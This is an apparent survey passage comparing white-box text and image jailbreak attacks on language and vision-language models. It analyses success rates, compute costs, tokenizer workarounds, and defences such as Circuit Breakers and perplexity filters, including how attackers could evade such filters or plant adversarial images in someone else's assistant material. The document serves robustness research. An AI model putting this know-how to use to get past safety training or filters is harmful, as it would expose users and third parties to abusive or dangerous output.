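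GPT-2 was used in both experiments, and ARCA succeeded on 84% of the toxic phrases but only 11.1% of the test cases. The toxic-word experiment allowed more tokens, but that can't fully explain the gap, since ARCA reached only 30.6% on the test cases when allowed up to 200 tokens. The test cases were probably harder because their targets were chosen to be rare. The test-case results show that ARCA can miss solutions, but not how many it missed on Vicuna.

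The test also used harmless targets and a model with no safety training. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 to limit the computation that brute force required. They dropped toxic targets because a word chosen in advance might be so unlikely that even brute force would not find an input that produced it.

This second problem limits what the method can test. A million random sequences will usually reveal an output that one sequence in a million produces, but not one that is much rarer. Suppose safety training made working inputs a thousand times rarer, so that only one in a billion succeeded. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 10^126 of the 10^135 possible 30-token strings would still work, but an experimenter who tried a million would probably not find one to build a test case from. The chance would be about 0.1%. Brute force is most likely to fail on an aligned model with toxic targets,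 which is where the test would be most useful.

According to the paper's abstract, brute force can find adversarial inputs even when the text attacks fail. In the tests, brute force made GPT-2 produce unlikely but harmless tokens, although the abstract could be read as saying that it jailbroke an aligned model.

Later work on GCG faced the same uncertainty about failed searches. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how often a short optimized prompt, placed before a fixed passage, could force a chosen next token. For Falcon-7B, an openly available model without chat training, they drew some targets evenly from the full range of most to least likely tokens. Prompts of up to ten tokens forced 46% of these targets.

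Bhargava and colleagues had no independent proof that the other targets were reachable, so they treat their results as a lower bound. The remaining 54% may include both targets the search missed and targets that no ten-token prompt can produce. In support of the second possibility, they prove that some outputs of a single self-attention layer (the component that passes information between positions) cannot be produced by any input of a given length, although the limit loosens as the input grows. The proof does not cover a complete language model.

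In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini thought text might be easier to defend than images because it offers an attacker far fewer possible inputs. But he said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and he doubted anyone could do the same for a language model. If he is right, a language model's apparent resistance to text attacks deserves less trust than an image classifier's resistance to PGD.

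### Forcing the same words with an image

In the third experiment, Carlini and colleagues kept the toxic phrases and the Open Assistant conversations, but replaced the adversarial tokens with an image. Within 500 steps of gradient descent, the attack succeeded in every case, on every model:

| Model | Success rate | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned version | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 |
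| MiniGPT-4, human-feedback version | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 |

The distortion is the straight-line distance between the starting image x and the adversarial image x′:

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 2.51 spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by less than two brightness levels out of 256. The changes were small on every model. LLaVA's mean distortion is about a third to a fifth of the other models', although Carlini and colleagues call it ten times as vulnerable.

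The size of the distortion hardly matters to a malicious user, who has nobody to hide the image from. The starting images were also random noise, so even an imperceptible change would leave the attacker with a picture of noise. Distortion would matter more to a third party planting an adversarial image in someone else's material, but they would need to know how much an ordinary photograph has to change. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that there is no inherent reason to keep the distortion small. They report it to show how little the search had to change the image, which helps compare the models when every success rate is 100%.

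A few examples come closer to real jailbreaks. Asked for an abusive letter to a neighbour, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA wrote polite complaints when they saw an unoptimized image and abusive letters when they saw an adversarial one. MiniGPT-4 also refused to help with a violent crime, then complied when the image changed, although its advice was poor. An image was present both times, which suggests that the optimization changed the response. But these are selected examples, and the 100% figure applies only to toxic phrases.

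### How well the text and image results match

The main comparison is between ARCA's 8% success rate on Vicuna and the 100% success rate of image attacks. This comparison is valid only if both attacks target the same underlying language model, and only MiniGPT-4 comes close to meeting that condition.

MiniGPT-4 keeps Vicuna frozen, while LLaVA's developers fine-tuned it. LLaMA Adapter uses learned prompts to bring visual information into the model's internal layers. Judging by its name, its nearest text-only counterpart is LLaMA, on which ARCA succeeded in 61% of cases, so the gap is much smaller.

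Even for MiniGPT-4, it is not entirely clear which weights match those of the text-only Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues attacked two versions of MiniGPT-4, one aligned by instruction tuning and one by human feedback. They list the text-only Vicuna as instruction-tuned, but they link to StableVicuna, a related model trained with human feedback. The attacks succeeded every time on both versions of MiniGPT-4, so this discrepancy probably doesn't change the result.

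The MiniGPT-4 comparison is otherwise reasonably fair. The phrases, conversations and word check were the same. Carlini and colleagues chose the limit of 30 text tokens to match the image experiments, and an image fills 32 positions in MiniGPT-4. They did not run ARCA on MiniGPT-4 with an ordinary image, which would have removed the remaining doubt about the weights. However, a few misjudged swear words cannot explain the gap between 8% and 100%.

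The result shows that Vicuna could still produce toxic text after alignment training, given the right input vectors. This makes ARCA's failure weaker evidence of general robustness. But the result doesn't prove that a working text input existed, because the vectors that an image produces need not match those of any sequence of tokens.

*Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey from September 2023, cites this paper and the image attack by Qi and colleagues but draws a stronger conclusion, that multimodal models have "reduced defenses" against white-box attacks. That may be true of LLaVA, whose backbone changed. In MiniGPT-4, the backbone's learned refusals stayed the same, and the attacker gained an input that is much easier to optimize. Adding an image input makes the whole system easier to attack, but it doesn't necessarily make the language model inside less safe.

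### The conjecture about stronger text attacks

Carlini and colleagues ended by conjecturing that a better text attack might draw harmful output from an aligned language model. Using images, they had found input vectors that produce such output, and their GPT-2 test had shown that existing text searches miss solutions. Neither finding is conclusive, since the vectors might have no equivalent in text and the missed solutions involved only harmless tokens and an unaligned model. Together, though, the findings made it unwise to treat the failure of ARCA and GBDA as evidence that Vicuna was safe.

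GCG confirmed the conjecture a month later. Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, used it to make Vicuna-7B reproduce 88% of a set of harmful strings, while GBDA failed on all of them. Carlini and colleagues had proposed that any new text attack should pass their solvable cases before researchers use it to judge a model's robustness. Zou and colleagues tested GCG on harmful strings and requests instead, so their results do not show how often GCG misses a solution that exists.

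## Side-by-side attacks on models that feed image features into a language model

Carlini and colleagues ran their text attacks on Vicuna and their image attacks on vision-language models, so they did not compare the two on exactly the same system. Qi and colleagues ran both on the version of MiniGPT-4 that uses the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and the image attack was much more effective. Later studies replaced the older text search with GCG, and in one of them the text attack was more effective. The results seem to differ mostly because of what the attackers optimized the image to do and whether they made a new input for each request.

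### One image against 32 tokens

In MiniGPT-4, the image comes before the request. For their text attack, Qi and colleagues replaced the image with 32 optimized tokens, one for each position it had filled.

Both searches tried to make the same 66 derogatory sentences more probable. These sentences insult one gender, one race and humanity in general. The text could consist of any tokens. There were four versions of the image. One could take any pixel values, and the pixels of the other three had to stay within 16, 32 or 64 brightness levels of those in the panda photograph.

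The text search used about 12 times as much computation as the image search but ended with a higher loss, even when the image had to stay within 16 levels of the photograph.

To find out whether a lower loss meant a better jailbreak, they paired each input with 40 harmful instructions that had played no part in the optimization. They sampled ten answers per instruction and checked by hand whether each contained the harmful content requested. Every answer counted separately, so repeated attempts do not inflate these rates:

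| Type of instruction | Harmless image | Image within 16 levels | Image without a limit | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the text attack can also compromise the model's safety but is weaker than the image attack. The text attack was weaker than the unlimited image in every row, but its results were uneven. It more than doubled the rate of identity attacks, and on disinformation it beat the tightly limited image by ten points. On violence and crime, it cut the rate by about half compared with no attack.

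The paper gives no overall rate, but its percentages are consistent with 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions in the four categories. Weighted that way, the model gave harmful answers about 40% of the time with a harmless image, 82% with the unlimited image and 46% with the text. The text attack had very little effect over all 40 instructions because a lower rate on violence cancelled most of its gains elsewhere. The last row probably covers only three instructions, so its 26.7% and 20.0% would be eight and six harmful answers.

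It is unclear why the optimized text made the model less likely to help with violence. The tokens may have led it to produce abuse like that in the 66 sentences instead of answering the request. An abusive but irrelevant answer would count as a failure, so the success rate could fall even if the model refused no more often. The drop could also be due to chance, since the results come from a single optimized text and another run might have found a better one.

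### What the first comparison leaves open

The model complied with about half of the violence and disinformation instructions before any attack. On violence, the image raised the success rate by only 34 points, from 50% to 84%. Because the model already complied so often, these results are weak evidence of how the two attacks would compare on a model that refuses almost everything.

Qi and colleagues also attacked a more cautious model, a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, but only with images. They tested it on the 1,225 most challenging entries in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. LLaVA's continuations were toxic 9.2% of the time with a harmless image and 52.3% of the time with their best adversarial image. The attack on InstructBLIP, another adapter model with a frozen Vicuna, also used only images, so MiniGPT-4 is the only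 model in the study with results for both text and image attacks.

On the same benchmark, MiniGPT-4's text and image results were much closer than on the 40 instructions. The measure here is the share of continuations that a classifier gives at least one of six toxic attributes:

| Classifier | Harmless image | Image within 16 levels | Image without a limit | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 34.8% | 53.6% | 66.0% | 54.8% |
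| Detoxify | 29.1% | 46.4% | 61.0% | 49.2% |

The optimized text matched the tightly limited image on one toxicity classifier and slightly beat it on the other, even though its loss on the 66 sentences was higher. Evidently, an attack can do worse on the objective it optimizes and still elicit text that is at least as toxic on other prompts.

According to Perspective, the text attack produced profanity almost as often as the unlimited image did (40.4% of continuations versus 43.3%), but it produced identity attacks, or hateful comments about particular groups, less than half as often (7.0% versus 17.4%). These rates don't measure whether the model would help with a harmful request, so they are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the results on the 40 instructions.

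The position of the adversarial text may also have mattered. It came before the request, where the image would have been. In Carlini and colleagues' tests on LLaMA, ARCA did far better when its tokens came after the question. Using the image's position makes the comparison symmetrical, but a text attacker could choose a better one.

Qi and colleagues note that no theory guarantees an advantage for image attacks over text attacks, and that better discrete searches might narrow the gap.

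### GCG on the same frozen model

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, tried GCG on the same Vicuna-13B version of MiniGPT-4. They focused mainly on a combined attack on image and text, but they also tested attacks on each one alone.

They optimized one GCG suffix for 66 requests from AdvBench, the set of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. They also optimized a "prefix image" for the same requests and target prefixes, so it differs from the suffix mainly in being an image. They then reran the 2023 attack to make a "corpus image", optimized on the 66 derogatory sentences. They tested all three inputs on 100 new AdvBench requests and judged the answers by hand, counting only harmful output that was relevant and useful.

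They also used the 40 instructions from the 2023 study, this time with five answers each. The last column of the table combines the four categories with the same weights as before:

| Attack | 66 requests used to make it | 100 new requests | The 40 instructions from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 37% | 46% |
| GCG suffix | 68.2% | 50% | 51.5% |
| Prefix image | 89.4% | 83% | 68% |
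| Corpus image | not applicable | 64% | 81.5% |

On new AdvBench requests, the prefix image beat the suffix by 33 points. With 100 requests, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, but it could much more easily produce the suffix's 13-point gain over no attack.

The image leads partly because it generalizes better. The two inputs were 21 points apart on the requests used to make them. On new requests, the suffix lost 18 points and the image lost 6. An image seems better able to carry a general instruction to comply, while a suffix seems to depend more on the requests it was made for. This fits the 2023 results, in which the image worked on violence instructions unrelated to the 66 sentences and the text did not.

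AutoPrompt's text and GCG's suffix each raised the overall rate on the 40 instructions by about 6 points, even though GCG is the stronger search and its suffix stood next to the answer. The two texts had different objectives, and GCG's came from AdvBench requests, most of which ask for dangerous or illegal guidance, so the result is weak evidence that GCG is no better. It does show that a stronger search doesn't automatically produce a good universal suffix.

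GCG did not repeat the odd fall on violence, where its rate was 57.3%, the same as with no attack. An adversarial image can also do worse than no attack. On hostility to humanity, the prefix image's rate was 6.7% against a baseline of 33.3%, though the category is tiny and the difference is between one harmful answer and five. Wang and colleagues attribute the low rate to subject matter, because the AdvBench requests used to optimize the image are closer to violence and crime.

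Which image worked better also depended on the test set. The prefix image was 19 points ahead on AdvBench, and the corpus image was about 13 points ahead on the 40 instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a typical failure of each. With the prefix image, the model sometimes agreed to help and then wrote something harmless, while with the corpus image it sometimes wrote something hateful that did not follow the instruction. Choosing a single image attack to represent all of them can therefore change the result by as much as many published differences between methods.

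The result for the corpus image itself reproduced well. Its overall rate on the 40 instructions was 81.5%, compared with 82% for the unlimited image, calculated from the original study's percentages.

In this experiment, the image filled 32 positions and the suffix was 20 tokens long, and the budgets also differed. Wang and colleagues used the published code for GCG and for the corpus image but did not compare running times, so their results cannot be used to update the estimate of a 12-fold difference in compute.

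### A comparison in which text came out ahead

The ranking reversed in Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models via Dissonance-Guided Suffix Optimization and Image–Phrase Injection*. The paper proposes a new attack that uses both text and images, and compares it with several older ones on 50 AdvBench requests. The older attacks include GCG and the corpus image. The success rates here are second-hand, from a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes:

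| Model | Language backbone | GCG | Corpus image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | 78% | 56% |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna-7B | 34% | 24% |
| LLaVA | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 50% | 26% |

GCG leads by 39 requests to 28 on MiniGPT-4, 17 to 12 on InstructBLIP and 25 to 13 on LLaVA. The InstructBLIP difference is small enough to be due to chance. InstructBLIP is also a less clean test of a text attack because it adapts its image features to the user's request, so a suffix may change those features as well as the text.

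Judging errors probably don't explain the result. According to the paper's supplement, a language model judged each answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and only answers that scored 5 and had at least 80 characters counted as successes. The researchers then read 400 of the successful answers and found one that was nonsense and none that were cut short. This check suggests that false successes are rare, but it can't detect successes that the judge missed.

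The more likely explanation is that GCG tailored its suffix to each request, while the image attack did not tailor its image. The Paper Notes summary lists GCG's running time on MiniGPT-4 as 232.1 seconds per request, which implies a separate search for each one. The attacker uses the same corpus image for every request and makes it without knowing any of them.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GCG optimized one suffix for many requests, and the suffix's success rate was 14 points lower than the corpus image's. The suffix worked more often on the requests used to optimize it (68.2%) than on new ones (50%), so optimizing a suffix for a single request should raise the rate further. A fair comparison would test that suffix against an image optimized for the same request and target prefix, but the experiment did not include such an image.

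The result is still useful for assessing practical risk. If an attacker has the weights and about four minutes per request, GCG looks like a better choice on these models than a ready-made corpus image. But 50 requests would take more than three hours, whereas the corpus image needs no further optimization.

The paper also contains evidence that text alone can do very well on MiniGPT-4. Its new suffix search does not use gradients. It compares the target model with another model that has been tuned to give harmful answers, and looks for tokens that the harmful model considers likely and the target does not. On part of MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with accompanying pictures, the summary gives these success rates:

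- 11.59% with no optimization
- 31.68% with the image part of the attack alone
- 87.43% with the suffix alone

The image part only writes a short phrase into the picture and adjusts its appearance, so it has far less freedom than an adversarial image. The result therefore doesn't show that text attacks are stronger than image attacks, but 87.43% is hard to reconcile with the idea that text attacks on an adapter model are inherently weak.

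The paper appeared in 2026, but all three models date from 2023. The ranking could easily change on newer open models, which were safety-trained differently and connect the image encoder to the language model in different ways.

### How much depends on what the image was made for

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* that the corpus image also did badly on AdvBench compared with another adversarial image, as we would expect if it poorly represented image attacks on that benchmark. They attacked InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, both with 13-billion-parameter Vicuna backbones. The other image was optimized partly to make the model produce toxic words after harmless sentence openings. Both images had to stay within 32 brightness levels of an ordinary picture.

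Four automated judges scored the answers to AdvBench requests. These are the results for InstructBLIP:

| Judge | Harmless image | Corpus image | New image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 4.8% | 43.5% |
| Detoxify | 0.6% | 7.8% | 44.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 48.3% | 76.4% |

All four judges rated the new image as more effective, but the success rate for the corpus image ranged from 4.8% to 77.9% depending on the judge. Perspective and Detoxify look for abusive language, so they miss politely worded harmful advice. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, flagged most answers as unsafe even with a harmless image. With GPT-4o as the judge, an answer counted as a success only if it received the highest of ten possible scores.

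On LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o, were 9.2% for the harmless image, 15.9% for the corpus image and 47.5% for the new one. The corpus image had little effect, but the new image, optimized with a better objective, succeeded roughly three times as often as the corpus image.

Kim and colleagues think the corpus image lost to GCG on AdvBench because of the subject matter of the 66 sentences. Detoxify rated 75% of the sentences as explicitly toxic, along with 71.4% of the RealToxicityPrompts entries but only 1.5% of the AdvBench requests. The corpus image was therefore better suited to RealToxicityPrompts than to AdvBench.

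They also argue that such images mostly amplify toxicity already present and do not really break the model's safety training. To support this, they gave the models a harmless image and wrote the opening of the answer themselves. Mildly worded openings almost never led to harmful continuations, while the most toxic ones did about 20% of the time.

That shows toxic context matters, but the stronger claim seems overstated. On InstructBLIP, the corpus image raised GPT-4o's success rate on AdvBench from 14.3% to 48.3%, and almost none of those requests are explicitly toxic. In the 2023 study, a corpus image raised compliance with violence instructions by 34 points. The corpus image is probably a real jailbreak, though badly targeted.

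Kim and colleagues used GCG only together with an adversarial image, so their study has no text-only result to compare with these. It does show how much room image attacks had to improve. Image objectives have improved as well as text searches, although discussions of the gap focus mostly on the latter.

### Whether visual training weakened the refusals

Image attacks might also succeed because training a language model to handle pictures weakens its refusals. There is fairly good evidence that this happens when developers retrain the language model itself. In Zong and colleagues' tests, for example, MiniGPT-v2 answered harmful text requests that its parent model refused.

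Because MiniGPT-4's developers left Vicuna frozen, such damage cannot explain the results on that model or why it complied with about 40% of harmful instructions before any attack. Either Vicuna's refusals were already weak or adding a picture weakened them, and the baseline cannot distinguish between these explanations because it always included a picture. Qi and colleagues point out that MiniGPT-4 is identical to Vicuna when it has no picture, so sending it the same 40 instructions as text alone would be an easy way to find out which explanation is correct.

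Results for models with retrained backbones are harder to interpret. With a harmless image, Kim and colleagues did not find that LLaVA-1.5, which has a retrained Vicuna, complied more often than InstructBLIP, which has a frozen one, although retraining might be expected to have that effect. By GPT-4o's scores, LLaVA-1.5 gave fully harmful answers to 9.2% of AdvBench requests, and InstructBLIP to 14.3%. On StrongREJECT requests, the figures were 12.0% and 34.7%. On two other sets of requests, the models were about equal.

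This comparison suggests that freezing the backbone doesn't guarantee a safer model. But it is only weak evidence that retraining is harmless, because the models also differ in their image encoders, their training data, and perhaps their releases of Vicuna. Zong and colleagues ran a much better test by comparing a retrained model with its own parent.

Restoring lost refusals does not stop either attack. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a LLaVA model after Zong and colleagues' safety fine-tuning. The model resisted an attack that writes the harmful words into a picture, but GCG and an adversarial image optimized to make the model begin its answer by complying both succeeded. This suggests that lost refusals are not the main reason these two attacks work.

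Yin and colleagues ran image attacks and GCG on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. They wanted to test a defence against every kind of attack, so they kept the requests and settings from each attack's original paper. This makes their results a poor basis for judging whether text or image attacks are stronger.

A different weakness is that refusals learned from text may not cover images. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) tested this on six leading models by hiding harmful requests in images, for instance as visual riddles or as symbols with a key, and found that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images. In the comparisons of adversarial images and suffixes, though, the harmful request is always written in plain text, where the model's refusals should apply. The adversarial image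 has to override those refusals, so a gap in their coverage can explain at most part of its success.

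## Side-by-side attacks on a model that turns images into tokens

Image and suffix attacks differ much less on Meta's Chameleon than on an adapter model, because Chameleon turns a picture into 1,024 tokens before the backbone processes it. In October 2024, Rando and colleagues attacked Chameleon with images and with GCG, using the same objective for both. The images succeeded slightly more often and took less computation, but only when a smooth substitute replaced part of the image tokenizer. GCG did better with Chameleon's own tokenizer.

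### Getting a gradient past the codebook

Chameleon encodes each image as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, so its backbone can receive at most 8,192^1,024, or about 10^4,007, distinct images. That is far fewer than the possible pixel combinations, but far more than the roughly 10^95 strings that 20 text tokens allow. The attacker has plenty of possible inputs but has difficulty finding a good one.

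Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, describe such a codebook as dividing the space of encoder outputs into cells, with one token for each cell. If z is the encoder's output at one position and e is the vector that the backbone receives there, the chain rule gives that position's contribution to the pixel gradient:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂e · ∂e/∂z · ∂z/∂x

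The middle term is zero inside a cell, so the whole product is zero and PGD leaves the image as it is.

Rando and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate the codebook step. Its output varies smoothly with z, so the middle term is no longer zero and the attacker can run PGD through the encoder, the shortcut and the backbone. They tried two versions of the shortcut.

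A one-dimensional example shows how this helps and how it can mislead. Suppose the codebook has entries at 0 and 1, z starts at 0.1, and the loss is (e − 0.4)². The real tokenizer rounds every z below 0.5 to 0, so the loss stays at 0.16 throughout that range. A crude substitute that passes z through unchanged has a useful gradient, and PGD can follow it to z = 0.4, where the loss is zero. But the real tokenizer still rounds 0.4 to 0, so with it the loss is 0.16 again and the image is no better than at the start.

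A trained substitute should approximate the codebook more closely than this on ordinary images. But PGD changes the image in whatever way lowers the loss, and this may produce unusual images for which the approximation is poor.

### One attack for each request

The main test used 80 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. For each request, Rando and colleagues made separate adversarial images and a separate GCG suffix. The percentages convert to whole numbers of requests:

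| Attack | Success rate | Requests out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Images, higher of the two rates | 71.3% | 57 |
| Images, lower of the two rates | 70.0% | 56 |
| GCG | 63.8% | 51 |

The better image attack therefore leads GCG by six requests. To see whether that could be chance, we can treat the two rates as independent samples and calculate the standard error of their difference:

√( 0.7125 · 0.2875 / 80 + 0.6375 · 0.3625 / 80 ) ≈ 0.074

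The difference is 0.075, almost exactly one standard error. Two equally good attacks would differ by at least that much in roughly three out of ten such experiments. The 95% interval runs from an advantage of about 7 points for GCG to one of about 22 points for images.

Strictly, the samples are not independent, because both attacks were tested on the same requests. The significance of the six-request lead therefore depends on which requests each attack succeeded on. If the images succeeded on all 51 of GCG's requests and six more, all six disagreements would favour the images, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If instead, at the same overall rates, the images succeeded on 16 requests that GCG missed and GCG succeeded on 10 that the images missed, a lead of six could easily arise by chance.

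Even taken at face value, this lead is much smaller than those on MiniGPT-4. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an image beat a GCG suffix by 33 points on new requests. On Chameleon, GCG made a new suffix for every request, an advantage it also had in Pi and colleagues' comparison, where text came out ahead. But the image attack also made a new image for every request, so this test is fairer in that respect.

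### Putting the real tokenizer back

Rando and colleagues measured the image rates of 71.3% and 70.0% on a modified Chameleon, with the substitute still in place and passing its continuous output to the backbone. When they tested the images with the real tokenizer, the rates fell to 47.5% and 0.0%.

The 47.5% success rate means the images worked on 38 requests, 13 fewer than GCG. That gap is about two standard errors, so it is better evidence of a difference than the six-request gap in the images' favor. Where the success rate was 0.0%, the optimization had produced no change that remained after the codebook converted the image to tokens, much as in the one-dimensional example.

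An attack's success on a model modified with the substitute is little evidence of how vulnerable the original is to images, because anyone who can replace part of the model can also retrain it to stop refusing. The substitute doesn't matter to a white-box attacker who only wants harmful text, since they have the weights and can run whatever version of the model they like. But an image that needs the substitute doesn't work as ordinary input to the unmodified Chameleon, as a GCG suffix does, so it would be useless to a third party who plants it in material for someone else's assistant.

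The substitute also removes the feature that made Chameleon an interesting test, because the backbone then receives image features as continuous vectors, as in an adapter model. The 71.3% rate is therefore better evidence of how a fusion model responds to continuous image inputs than of what an image can do when it must be converted into tokens.

The 47.5% rate may not be the best that images could do on the real model, because PGD optimized them for the substitute and used the real tokenizer only for testing. An attacker could run each image through the real tokenizer during the search and keep the one with the lowest true loss. GCG already checks its candidates on the real model, and doing the same for images would take one extra forward pass per step.

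### One input for many requests

Rando and colleagues also optimized a single input for each attack on ten other requests and tested it on the 80. The two image attacks succeeded on 58 (72.5%) and 43 (53.8%) of these requests, and the GCG suffix succeeded on 40 (50.0%).

The better image now succeeds on 18 more requests than the suffix, a difference of about three standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other image succeeds on only three more requests than the suffix. Averaging the two images' success rates would hide how much the result depends on the choice of substitute.

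GCG's success rate fell by about 14 points when one suffix was used for every request, while the best success rate among image attacks did not change. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on MiniGPT-4, the suffix also generalized worse than the image.

The paper's abstract gives 72.5% as the share of prompts for which the images elicited harmful information. This rate is almost certainly also for the modified model. With the real tokenizer, even images made for a particular request reached only 47.5%, so it would be surprising if a single image made for ten other requests reached 72.5% under the same conditions. The drops to 47.5% and 0.0% were measured on images made for one request each, so they don't show how far the rates for the universal images would fall. If the better universal image lost 24 points, the smaller of those two drops, its rate would be about 49%, level with the suffix.

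The study therefore gives good evidence that continuous inputs generalize better than suffixes on Chameleon, but much weaker evidence that images do. The images also did not reliably work on other models.

### Counting the compute

Rando and colleagues estimated that their image attack needed about a third of GCG's compute, although it optimized about 50 times as many tokens. Both searches took about 100 steps. They measured compute by counting each token's forward passes through the model, and counted a backward pass as three forward passes.

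An image step runs one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 image tokens, which comes to four units per token. A GCG step runs the same two passes over 20 suffix tokens and then a forward pass for each of 512 candidates:

Image: 100 × 4 × 1,024 = 409,600

GCG: 100 × (4 + 512) × 20 = 1,032,000

GCG's total is about 2.5 times as large, and the gradient accounts for only 8,000 units of it.

This count covers only the tokens that the attacker optimizes. The model also has to process the request and the target prefix in every pass, because the loss depends on them. Suppose these add m tokens. The ratio of GCG's compute to the image attack's becomes

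516 · (20 + m) / ( 4 · (1,024 + m) )

The extra tokens hardly affect the image attack, which already processes 1,024 tokens and does so only once per step. GCG has to process them again for every candidate. With 60 extra tokens, a modest allowance for a short request, its formatting and a target prefix, the totals are:

| Tokens counted | Image | GCG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized tokens only | 0.41 million | 1.03 million | 2.5 |
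| With 60 tokens of request and target | 0.43 million | 4.13 million | 9.5 |

The image attack's total rises by 6%, and GCG's quadruples. A ratio of 9.5 is also closer to the 12-fold difference that Qi and colleagues reported on MiniGPT-4, although they used a different text search and accounting method.

GCG can avoid some of this work. The model processes tokens from left to right, so changing the suffix doesn't affect the model's internal results for the request before it. An attacker can compute those results once and cache them for reuse with every candidate suffix. The target prefix comes after the suffix, so the model has to process it again for each one.

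If 40 of the 60 extra tokens precede the suffix and 20 follow it, caching reduces the tokens processed per candidate from 80 to 40. The candidate tests then take about 2.05 million units, and the ratio falls to roughly 4.8. The attacker can also cache the suffix tokens that precede the swapped one. If the swap position is random, the model reprocesses an average of 10.5 of the 20 suffix tokens. That reduces the candidate tests to about 1.56 million units and the ratio to about 3.7.

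Caching saves little computation in image attacks. If the image comes before the request, every token after it depends on pixels that change at each step, so there is nothing to reuse. If the image comes after the request, caching saves at most 40 of 1,084 tokens.

Counting a backward pass as three forward passes also favours GCG. A common rule of thumb for training is two, and about half of that work computes gradients for the model's weights, which an attacker doesn't need. With a factor of one, the image total for the 1,024 optimized tokens would fall to about 205,000 units, and GCG would use about five times as much compute even under the original count.

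On the other hand, the count omits the image encoder and the training of the substitute. The encoder probably makes little difference, since the language model in such systems has 10 to 100 times as many parameters as the image tokenizer, according to Bhagwatkar and colleagues. The attacker trains the substitute only once and can then use it for any number of images. Checking each image with the real tokenizer would raise the count from four units per token to five, increasing the image total by a quarter.

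The image attack therefore takes less compute under every reasonable way of counting, probably by a factor of between three and ten. But this is the compute needed to make images that work with the substitute. Images that work with the real tokenizer would take more compute per success, and that figure is undefined for the version that scored 0.0%, since it had no successes.

### A defence trained on text

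Rando and colleagues also tested Circuit Breakers, a method that trains the model's internal activations rather than its refusals. It changes the activations during a harmful answer so that they no longer resemble those that originally produced such answers. The model may still begin to comply, but its output usually becomes incoherent before it writes anything useful. Developers also train the model to keep its activations on harmless text unchanged, so that its ordinary answers don't get worse.

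The training examples here contained only text. Even so, images succeeded on only 0.0% to 3.8% of requests after training, and GCG on 10.0%. If there were again 80 requests, that is at most three for the images and eight for GCG. The difference between three and eight could easily be chance, but the fall from the original rates is much too large to be.

This result suggests that image and suffix attacks end up relying on much the same internal process. If adversarial images bypassed the model's safety training by a separate visual route, a defence trained only on text should have missed them. Circuit Breakers acts on the activations that accompany the answer, and the backbone has to produce that answer whether an image or a suffix prompted it.

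This result doesn't show that the defended model is safe from either attack. Both searches optimize for a target prefix, and Circuit Breakers is designed to interrupt the harmful output that follows a compliant opening. An objective that covered more of the answer, or also tried to restore the original activations, would be a harder test.

### Perplexity as a filter

A perplexity filter tries to catch an adversarial input before the model answers it. Perplexity measures how surprising a sequence of tokens is to a language model:

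perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word makes some continuations much more likely than others. GCG suffixes tend to be nonsense and have high perplexity, so a filter can reject any message whose perplexity is above a threshold.

This formula doesn't work for images in an adapter model, because the image vectors are not tokens and the backbone assigns them no probabilities. Chameleon does predict image tokens, so the formula works for both images and text. Rando and colleagues found that optimizing text with GCG raised its token perplexity, while optimizing images lowered theirs.

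A filter that rejects high-perplexity inputs would therefore catch suffixes and let adversarial images through. It might reject more ordinary images than adversarial ones, since the model finds the adversarial ones easier to predict. A developer could also set a minimum perplexity for images, but it would have to be low enough to accept simple ones such as a blank page, whose tokens are presumably also easy to predict. An attacker could add perplexity to the loss to keep it within the normal range, which should be easier with PGD than with a search over tokens.

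This practical advantage of images would not show up in a comparison of success rates. It matters when an attacker wants to use the finished input on somebody else's copy of the model, since an attacker who runs the model privately has no filter to evade.

### Image tokens in later models

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images and text together, lists Emu3 alongside Chameleon as a model that represents both as discrete tokens. It describes safety research on such models in general as still limited. *FusionAudit* (2026) is a more recent robustness audit of models built to be multimodal from the start.

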